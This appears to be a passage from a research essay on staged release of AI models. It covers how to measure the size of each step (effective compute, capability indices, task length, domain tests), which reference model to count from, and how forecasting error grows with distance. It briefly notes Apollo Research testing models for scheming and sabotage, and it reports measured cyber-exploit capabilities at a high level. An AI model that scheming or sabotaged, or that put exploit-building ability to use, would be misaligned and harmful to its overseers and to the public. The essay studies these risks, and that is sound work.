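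Weiss was a researcher who meant no harm, so his study does not contradict OpenAI's statement in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it shows that OpenAI could have missed similar use by someone malicious. Monitoring forums would not detect a person who quietly filled in a government web form. Technology Science published the study only on 18 December, after OpenAI had released the last model, and a malicious user would have had no reason to publish at all.

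The experiment also weakens the assumption that GPT-2 became dangerous gradually as it grew. The 124M model was already good enough to fool people with short comments on a narrow subject. For this kind of misuse, the first release, in February, mattered most, and smaller later steps would not have helped. Larger models may matter more for long articles, where coherence is harder to maintain. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

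OpenAI warned in August that findings by its partners might also change its plan for the last release, but it did not say what credibility score or number of incidents would be enough. The Middlebury researchers found that fine-tuned GPT-2 models could write consistent propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI reported this in November and released the model anyway. Because OpenAI set no limit in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence from the earlier stages passed a test or whether OpenAI would have released the model after any plausible result.

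### Larger models from other groups

By November, OpenAI's decision also mattered less than it had in February. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the largest GPT-2. NVIDIA had already trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published its replica, partly to show that it could be done.

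In September 2019, Salesforce's *CTRL* paper announced the release of full trained versions of a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. Users could steer the model towards a particular style or subject with short codes, which made it easier to produce a convincing news story or product review. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release to study.

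This makes the final stage weak evidence about step size. If nobody misused the 1.5B model in some new way after November, that could be partly because people who wanted a model of that size had been able to download one since September. The release may have added little risk even if the Cornell survey had found a large gain in credibility. The last step was a doubling in parameters from OpenAI's previous release but a slight decrease from CTRL.

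## Choosing the scale and the starting point of the step

How large the last GPT-2 release looks depends on the scale and the starting point used to measure it. It looks like a large step on the detector results and a small one on the credibility survey. The starting point could be OpenAI's previous model or Salesforce's. A developer that wants to limit its steps has to choose both a scale and a starting point before it can set a numerical limit.

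Parameter count was a workable scale for GPT-2 because OpenAI trained all four sizes in much the same way. It is a poor guide to capability when models differ in data, algorithms and post-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores Inkling-Small at 150.2 on its general capability index and the larger Inkling at 148.7. The difference is within the margin of error, but the extra size clearly added little capability.

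### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A developer can estimate the compute for a whole training run before it starts by multiplying this figure by the planned number of chips and weeks.

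Raw compute understates progress, however, because better algorithms get more out of each calculation. Effective compute corrects for this. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as the model's error when it predicts text it has not seen.
2. Train models of several sizes with an older method and plot their performance against compute.
3. Train the new model and measure its performance in the same way.
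4. Read off the curve how much compute the older method would have needed to perform as well.
5. Divide that figure by the compute used for the reference model.

Suppose the reference model took 100 units of compute to train. The new model takes 200 units and performs as well as the older method would have with 400. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, a factor of two from more compute and a factor of two from better algorithms.

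The developer can complete this calculation only after training the new model. Until then, it has to assume a rate of algorithmic progress, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. They advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, but think it suits companies, which have the data to calculate it.

The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as compute increases but is only indirectly related to harm. Benchmarks may be closer to real use, but their scores can jump suddenly. A developer that promises steps of no more than "four times the effective compute" therefore has to name the measure, because the promise could mean different things under different measures.

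Loss has recently attracted interest as an industry-wide scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, a form of loss for which lower values mean better predictions. He also published OpenAI's own figures. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8.

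Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones. A developer might therefore know exactly how far its next model will move along this scale without knowing whether it will be dangerous.

### A general capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so an old model and a new one may have no informative benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, linked through models that were scored on several of the benchmarks.

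Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the method:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the observed scores together.

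Suppose α is 0.1 and a developer's next model has a capability of 157, up from 150. The expected score rises from 50% to 67% on a test of difficulty 150, but only from 95% to 98% on an easier test of difficulty 120. The same step is therefore barely visible in the easier test's scores.

Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch scores a model only after it has results on at least four benchmarks, so the score comes after training. The index has no maximum, and models will not outgrow it as long as Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

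Epoch's index is too imprecise for very small steps. Its 90% interval for GLM-5.2, which scores 152.0, runs from 150.2 to 154.0, so a model one point better would be hard to tell apart from it. Scores also shift as new results come in, even for models that nobody has retested. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, which would inflate those models' scores.

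The more serious problem for a release decision is that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model could become much better at attacking computers while its score rose by a point or two.

### What a fourfold step amounts to

A developer that sets its steps in effective compute will want to know roughly what they mean in months and in capability. Suppose the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, and algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 to 30 a year. If *G* is that yearly factor, the time the field takes to advance by a factor *s* is

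*t* = ln *s* / ln *G* years.

For a fourfold step, this gives 0.51 years if *G* is 15 and 0.41 years if *G* is 30, or about five to six months. Epoch's analysis, with data from September 2026, found that the highest score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Multiplying the time by this rate converts the step to index points.

| Step in effective compute | Time at the industry's pace | Rise in the index at 14 points a year |
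|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4–3.1 months | 3–4 points |
| 4 times | 4.9–6.1 months | 6–7 points |
| 10 times | 8.1–10.2 months | 9–12 points |

Both inputs are uncertain. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, rather than fivefold. At that rate, a fourfold step takes 5.2 to 6.7 months and corresponds to 6 to 8 points, so the result hardly changes. The efficiency figure is less certain, because researchers have published only a few estimates and do not agree on which measure of performance to use. Ho and colleagues' estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

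A larger source of error is the assumption that the index rises only because effective compute does. Much of the recent rise has come from *reinforcement learning*, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers and has produced models that reason at length before replying. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its V3, and the two came out less than a month apart. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, a gap about as large as a fourfold step in the table.

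On a scale that covered only the main training run, GLM-5.3 would have counted as no step from GLM-5.2, because the two share a base model. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute. But they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

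The number of index points that corresponds to a given increase in compute has also changed. Epoch found that the best models without this kind of reasoning had gained only 6 points a year. At that rate, a fourfold step in compute would correspond to about 3 points, less than half the figure in the table.

OpenAI's loss figures point to the same difficulty. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, it would have fallen by only 0.06 at the slower rate, while Epoch's score for OpenAI's best model rose by 29 points.

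When loss began to fall seven times as fast, record scores on the index stayed close to the same straight line up to June 2026. The pace may have increased since then, though by far less than sevenfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, when the earlier trend would have given about 168 in early November. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its main training run, but warns that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to mitigate.

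*Inference compute*, the calculation a model does when someone uses it, complicates the conversion further. The same weights perform better if the user lets the model reason for longer or try a task many times. If a model has a 20% chance of writing a working exploit on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. Real attempts are less independent, but an attacker who can check whether an exploit works still benefits from repeated tries. A developer comparing two models should therefore give both the same amount of inference compute.

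Industry averages may also mislead an individual company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, breaks the index down by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's overall rate for 2024 and 2025 therefore describes OpenAI fairly well and Anthropic badly. A developer that has trained several models should work out the conversion from its own results, and use the table only until it has them.

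### Task length

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and records which tasks a model completes. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Epoch AI studies trends in time horizons on a logarithmic scale because the horizons grow by doubling. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a fourfold step in effective compute makes the horizon 2.2 to 2.7 times as long. For example, if the longest tasks a model could complete half the time took four hours, those for its successor would take about nine to eleven hours.

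Task length is easier to picture than an index score, and it bears on misuse that requires long, unsupervised work, such as breaking into a network. But a long task is not necessarily dangerous, and a short answer to a question about a pathogen could matter more than a week of competent programming. The 50% success threshold is also arbitrary, since an attacker who can easily retry may accept a much lower success rate.

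The horizon scale is now largely unreliable for the strongest models. METR can measure a model's horizon only if some of its tasks are long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026 it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that range. At 14 index points a year and 5 points per doubling of the horizon, the horizon doubles about every four months, so METR would need to keep adding much longer tasks. The scale is still usable for weaker models, including many that a developer might publish as open weights.

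### Tests in one field of misuse

The remaining option is to measure the step by a model's capability in a particular dangerous field, which can give a different result from a general score. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in that field, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

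Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not show this lead, because both models scored near the maximum, but newer, harder tests, including ExploitBench, revealed it.

CyberGym is one of the tests on which models are close to the highest achievable score. Epoch estimates that about 5% of its tasks are described too vaguely to solve, which puts the practical ceiling near 95%, and suspects that even this is too high. GLM-5.3 closed about two-fifths of the gap between GLM-5.2's CyberGym score and that ceiling, although the gain looked modest. GLM-5.2 had scored far lower on ExploitBench, so there was much more room for a gain to show there.

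Even a good collection of tests can leave out part of the problem. An attacker has to find a weakness as well as exploit it, and when Epoch wrote, no public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for defensive work with the model, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, found only one low-severity vulnerability with the model's help.

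The most useful tests have the model do something close to the harm itself. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A developer can learn from this result, but not from a general capability score, what an attack would cost and that getting patches to users sooner might help.

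Domain tests, however, are expensive and narrow. Strong evidence about cyber attacks is very little help in judging biology. A developer can at least start testing during training, on partly trained versions of the model.

| Scale | When the developer knows it | Have current models outgrown it? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Training compute before training; the full figure afterwards | No, but it misses many gains from post-training | Planning the size and date of the next model |
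| General capability index | After training | No, provided that harder tests keep arriving | Comparing models from different developers |
| Task length | After training | Yes, at the top end | Tracking long, unsupervised work |
| Tests in one field of misuse | During and after training | Some tests | Deciding whether to publish |

A sensible developer would use compute to plan the next model and domain tests to decide whether to release it. If a model planned as a small, fourfold step in compute turned out to be far better at exploiting software, the test result should override the plan.

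### Where to start counting

The natural starting point is the developer's own last release, because the developer has been monitoring how that model is used. The factor *m*, by which the next model might multiply the rate of incidents, only makes sense relative to a model with a known incident record. Another developer's model can also be the starting point if it has been public long enough and outsiders have studied its misuse.

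A developer that wants to judge marginal risk has to start instead from the strongest open model available.

Thinking Machines took this approach when it assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small, the two open-weight models it published in July 2026. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and cyber attacks, requests for harmful content and actions, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

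Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested the models on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including children. The company says the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where safeguards were the relevant comparison, it says they found no meaningful weakness relative to those models.

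Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on the weapons and cyber tasks. They remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

On general capability, Epoch's scores are consistent with that conclusion. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scores 3.3 points higher than Inkling and 1.9 points higher than Inkling-Small. Testing the fine-tuned versions makes the evidence stronger, but the public account omits the scores from these tests and the size of difference that would have counted as material, so outsiders cannot check how close the decision was.

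Thinking Machines recognised that matching existing models on tests was not enough, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Publishing a model that scores no higher than existing ones could still bring in new users if it runs on much cheaper hardware.

The strongest available model can also change within a day. Epoch dates Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to 16 July, one day after Inkling. It scores 157.3, which is 5.3 points above GLM-5.2 and close to a fourfold step in effective compute. If another developer had been about to publish an equally capable model, its release would have been a large step on 15 July and no step once people could download Kimi K3. The developer's model would not have changed in between, and nobody would yet have known how people would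 use either one.

### How small differences add up

Suppose each new open model is 10% better at some dangerous task than the strongest one before it, and every developer treats a difference below 15% as immaterial. Every release passes this test, but after ten releases the ability has grown by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. At one release a month, this takes less than a year.

This can happen without any developer being careless. Ten companies could each publish one model and truthfully report that it had added little. Noisy tests make the problem worse, because a developer may report "no significant difference" when its model is 10% better. A study can easily be too small to detect a real gain, as in the Cornell survey of GPT-2.

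Small steps can also add up when a company measures each one from its own last release. Epoch scores five successive models from Z.ai, from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.2 in June 2026, at 141.3, 143.9, 146.2, 150.9 and 152.0. The largest step was 4.7 points, and the last was too small to distinguish confidently from zero, but the total was 10.7 points in under nine months. By the rough conversion above, that equals one and a half to two fourfold steps.

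The usual argument against withholding a model is that it achieves little when equally capable ones can be downloaded. This is a good argument for a single release. An attacker who cannot get Inkling can use GLM-5.2 instead, while researchers and businesses that would have preferred Inkling are worse off. Thinking Machines adds that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level.

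The reply is weaker for a model slightly better than everything available, because no exact equal exists. It also doesn't establish when the field as a whole should stop, since if every developer relies on this reply, each release helps justify the next.

### What a fixed reference point would add

Comparing each model with a fixed reference point would reveal this accumulation. Suppose developers agree to review any model that is more than 50% better than the reference at the dangerous task. If each release is 10% better than the last, the fourth is 46% better than the reference and needs no review, but the fifth is 61% better and triggers one.

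OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is one possible reference, since OpenAI published it in August 2025 with results from adversarial fine-tuning. Epoch scores it at 140.7. When Inkling came out, it was 3.3 points below GLM-5.2 and 8 points above gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' argument concerns the gap with GLM-5.2, while the gap with gpt-oss-120b indicates how far open models had moved in a year. Developers would also need to compare models on domain tests, because the general index could miss the abilities that matter most.

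The weights of an open-weight reference model remain available, so testers can run it on new benchmarks when the old ones become too easy. They should give both models the same budget for attempts and tools, and record the original results separately, so that later improvements to the reference do not raise the baseline unnoticed.

A developer whose model crosses a fixed limit need not always withhold it. If equally capable models are already public, it might be better to warn defenders, extend the period of hosted access or commission more outside tests. The limit would be more effective if many developers shared it, because a company that held back would then be less likely to see a rival publish an equally capable model soon after.

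Pachocki's proposal has this form, though he designed it for training frontier models, not for releasing weights. Developers would agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other indicators, and would not cross it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone. Further limits would follow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept such a cap. It also points out that companies use different training data and split text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare.

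A fixed reference would also need occasional revision. Heim and Koessler note that society may become better at managing models of a given capability, which would justify a higher limit, and that changes in the number or skill of attackers could justify moving it either way. They also describe limits that move automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the current largest model. Such a limit would rise with every new record and bring back the drift that the fixed reference was meant to expose. Developers should therefore raise a limit only when they have evidence that defences have improved or that the danger was smaller than they thought, and a rival's release of a stronger model is not evidence of either.

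## Forecasting the next model and how the error grows with distance

Once a developer has chosen a scale and a starting point, it can plan the next model as, say, a fourfold step in effective compute. It then has to predict what the extra compute will add to the model's dangerous abilities. Developers can forecast training loss accurately even over very large steps, but they are much worse at forecasting what a model will be able to do. The forecast for any given ability also becomes less certain as the next model gets further from the ones already tested.

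### Why smooth loss does not guarantee smooth capability

As training compute increases, a language model's loss tends to fall along a curve of the form

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*.

Here *C* is compute, *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and it closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code.

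But loss is an average over the test set, and a dangerous ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose one word in 100,000 concerns software exploits, and the model's loss on those words starts at the average. Halving the loss on those words would lower the overall loss by only 0.0005%, far too little to show up in a loss forecast.

Tasks with many steps can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step half the time will complete the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete it in 11% of attempts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time will complete it in 35%. A developer that gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts would have a 91% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

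This is part of a long dispute over *emergent abilities*. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size score near chance, while larger ones do much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the task. With a score that gives partial credit, the same models may improve smoothly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, add that studies often have too few models to show the shape of the curve. When they plotted many models together, several supposedly sudden abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from models weaker than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

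A better score does not always remove the jump, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained after researchers changed the metric. A developer deciding on a release also has to consider the pass-or-fail result, because an attacker gains little from an attack that nearly works. Partial-credit scores can help the developer anticipate a jump, but the success rate of complete attacks may still rise steeply. A curve that looks smooth once the large models exist also may not have been predictable beforehand.

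Loss becomes an even weaker guide when the training data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, provided they learned from the same data. Changing the data breaks this relationship. If a developer adds a lot of security code to its next model's training data, it can no longer rely on the old link between loss and skill at writing exploits. The text used to measure loss matters too. In the 2025 paper, one training collection looked better than another for answering questions in conversation when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but worse when it was measured on programming code.

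### The prediction interval

Because loss is not enough, a forecaster has to extend the trend in capability itself. The simplest way is to plot past models' scores against the logarithm of their effective compute, draw the best straight line through them and read off the value for the next model. A *prediction interval* puts a range around that value. Its width depends on the standard error of the prediction:

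*s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/*S*ₓₓ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *n* is the number of past models.
- *x*₀ is the position of the next model on the compute axis, and *x̄* is the average position of the past models.
- *S*ₓₓ measures how widely the past models are spread along that axis. To calculate it, take each model's distance from *x̄*, square it and add up the results.
- *s* is the typical distance between the past scores and the line. To calculate it, square each of those distances, add them up, divide by *n* − 2 and take the square root.

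The 95% interval is the value on the line plus or minus *t* times the standard error. A standard table gives *t* as 12.7 for three models, 3.18 for five and 2.31 for ten. It is larger for fewer models because fewer points give a poorer estimate of *s*.

Each term under the square root represents a different source of error. The 1 is the scatter of the next model around the true line, which would remain even if the forecaster knew that line. The 1/*n* reflects uncertainty about the line's height and shrinks as models accumulate. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope barely changes the forecast near the middle of the data, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance from there. A wide spread of past models increases *S*ₓₓ and makes the slope estimate more precise, so a few well-separated models can be more informative than many similar ones.

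Suppose a developer has released five models, each with four times the effective compute of the last, and their scores typically lie 2 points from the line. With the models numbered 1 to 5, *x̄* is 3 and *S*ₓₓ is 10. For the next fourfold step, *x*₀ is 6 and the standard error is 2 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.9), or 2.9 points. Multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 9.2 points either way. The table repeats the calculation for other cases with the same spacing and scatter.

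| Past models | One fourfold step ahead | Two fourfold steps ahead | Four fourfold steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±46 points | ±61 points | ±95 points |
| 5 | ±9.2 points | ±10.7 points | ±13.9 points |
| 10 | ±5.6 points | ±5.9 points | ±6.5 points |

On Epoch's general index, a fourfold step is worth roughly 6 or 7 points. With five past models and this much scatter, the margin of error would be larger than the expected gain. With three models, the forecast is useless at any distance. Ruan and colleagues note that studies of a single model family often have only three to five models, so a developer of open weights is probably in one of the upper rows. Solving the same formula for *x*₀ gives the largest step that keeps the top of the interval below a threshold.

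A straight line fitted to scores that run from 0% to 100% would eventually pass 100%. A forecaster can avoid this by converting each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fitting the line to those, and converting the forecast back to a percentage. For example, a forecast of 0 ± 1.5 in log-odds becomes 50%, with a range of 18% to 82%.

The interval holds only if the trend keeps its form. The forecaster calculates the interval from the scatter of past scores around a line, which doesn't show whether the line will bend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives an example from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers fitted curves to results from the first 80,000 steps of training and extended them to 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. All the curves explained more than 90%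 of the variation in the early results, but the one based on loss overshot the final accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

Even when the formula has the right form, the fit may be too uncertain to extrapolate far. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues compares several estimates of the same loss curve, each from a separate sample of 128 training runs at each of four model sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample implied a different value for *c*, the loss that more compute cannot remove. A developer with five released models has far less data. Its models also violate the formula's assumption of independence, because each one usually inherits data and methods from the last.

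### How accurate past forecasts were

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's ability to solve HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It recorded the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

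OpenAI could forecast this far ahead only by restricting the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, which let it estimate very low success rates. This method excludes tasks that no current model can do, which are often the ones that worry a developer most. The same report also describes a reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, on which accuracy had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier results would have predicted a further fall.

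Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained 16 small "ladder" models, in four sizes with four amounts of data each, and used them to predict the scores of two larger models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two targets. They first predicted each target's loss on the correct answers to a test, then converted that loss into accuracy. On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

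Some errors were much bigger, such as on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where the forecasts were too low by about 17% of the true accuracy. For a dangerous capability, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, without the intermediate loss, was much less accurate, with average errors of more than 30 points.

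Ruan and colleagues pooled 77 models from 21 families to address the shortage of models. One underlying measure explained nearly 80% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores, and three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the main measure rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families used compute more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues report that a fit to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions. The method is harder to use for planning because the measure is derived from a model's benchmark scores, so a developer must either train the next model first or make an additional forecast of the measure from compute.

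A 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues gives reason not to generalise from such successes. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The same task could also be predictable in one set of experiments but not in another. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a smooth curve in one set and an irregular one in another, although both used some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from only two projects and that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable.

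In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) studied how well the next leading models would do on particular benchmarks, which is closer to a release planner's problem. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each of six methods to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. The typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The best method predicted a model's general capability from its release date, then predicted its score from that capability. The best method that started from compute was slightly less accurate.

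Pimpale and colleagues then predicted results for January 2026. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they expected agents to score 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with more elicitation. Their best guess was that agents would reach 90% with strong elicitation in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They had few leading models to learn from, and some of their test periods covered only two months, so the errors in those tests are weak evidence of how large the error would be over a long step.

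How well a developer elicits its models' capabilities could matter more than its forecasting method. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. A developer that tests its old models with a simple set-up can extend the trend correctly and still forecast a score 29 points below what users will get from the next model.

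Newer work has improved some forecasts, mostly for narrow tasks or short steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* replaces loss with a measure tailored to each test, which cut the forecast error on HellaSwag from 9 points to 0.3. On SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, ordinary loss gave slightly better forecasts. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) trained small models to reason by generating images and predicted the error of a model 3.5 times larger than any in the fit. That model did 2% better than predicted on text tasks and 8% worse on a task that involved tracing curves.

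| Work | What it predicted | Basis of the forecast | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's success on selected coding problems | Several smaller models | 1,000 times the compute | Close on five of six groups |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Two models' accuracy on eight tests | 16 models | About 80 and 200 times the compute | 4 points on average |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Leading models' scores on six benchmarks | Earlier models from a set of 38 | The next group of releases | 8–20 points |
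| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | Accuracy on HellaSwag | Early training checkpoints | 18 times the training steps | 9 points using loss, 0.3 using a tailored measure |
| *Pixel is All You Need* | Error in visual reasoning | Models of 7.6 to 130 million parameters | 3.5 times the parameters | 2% and 8% |

The distances for Bhagia and colleagues' models are measured from the largest ladder model to each target. Error does not rise steadily with distance in the table, because the researchers predicted different things. A well-chosen coding score was predictable across a factor of 1,000, while predictions of HellaSwag accuracy were wrong over a factor of 18. A developer therefore cannot rely on a safe distance found in somebody else's experiment. It has to establish that its own measure of danger is predictable, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still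 describes such reliable prediction as a challenge.

### The AISI estimates of progress in cyber attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates leading models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For example, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute's view of the trend changed within a few months.

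In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It had warned that its curve was not a prediction, and anyone who used it as one would have underestimated both models.

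A forecaster who approves any step expected to no more than double the time horizon would have approved up to 8 months of frontier progress on the November estimate, but only 4.7 months on the February estimate. If the industry's effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, those are six- to tenfold and three- to fourfold steps in effective compute, respectively. If the February figure was right, the 8-month step would have multiplied the horizon by 2^(8/4.7), or about 3.2, instead of 2.

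The smaller step would not have been safe either. Epoch AI separately estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. On AISI's February trend, a lead that large would have turned the expected doubling into a more than fivefold rise. The two organisations use different tests, so this is only a rough estimate of the error.

After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a forecaster would have needed harder tests before using the trend to justify a step of any particular size. Both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before they began to fail. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

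The February estimate of the doubling time had seemed robust, because leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months. But leaving out one model at a time mainly shows whether the trend line depends on that model. To test extrapolation, a forecaster should leave out the newest or largest models and predict them from the rest, though even this can reveal only breaks in the trend that have already happened. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) runs this test with four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. It uses the error on the largest as the best available estimate of the error at larger sizes, where it expects predictions to be at least that far off.

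### How to look for a jump inside a planned step

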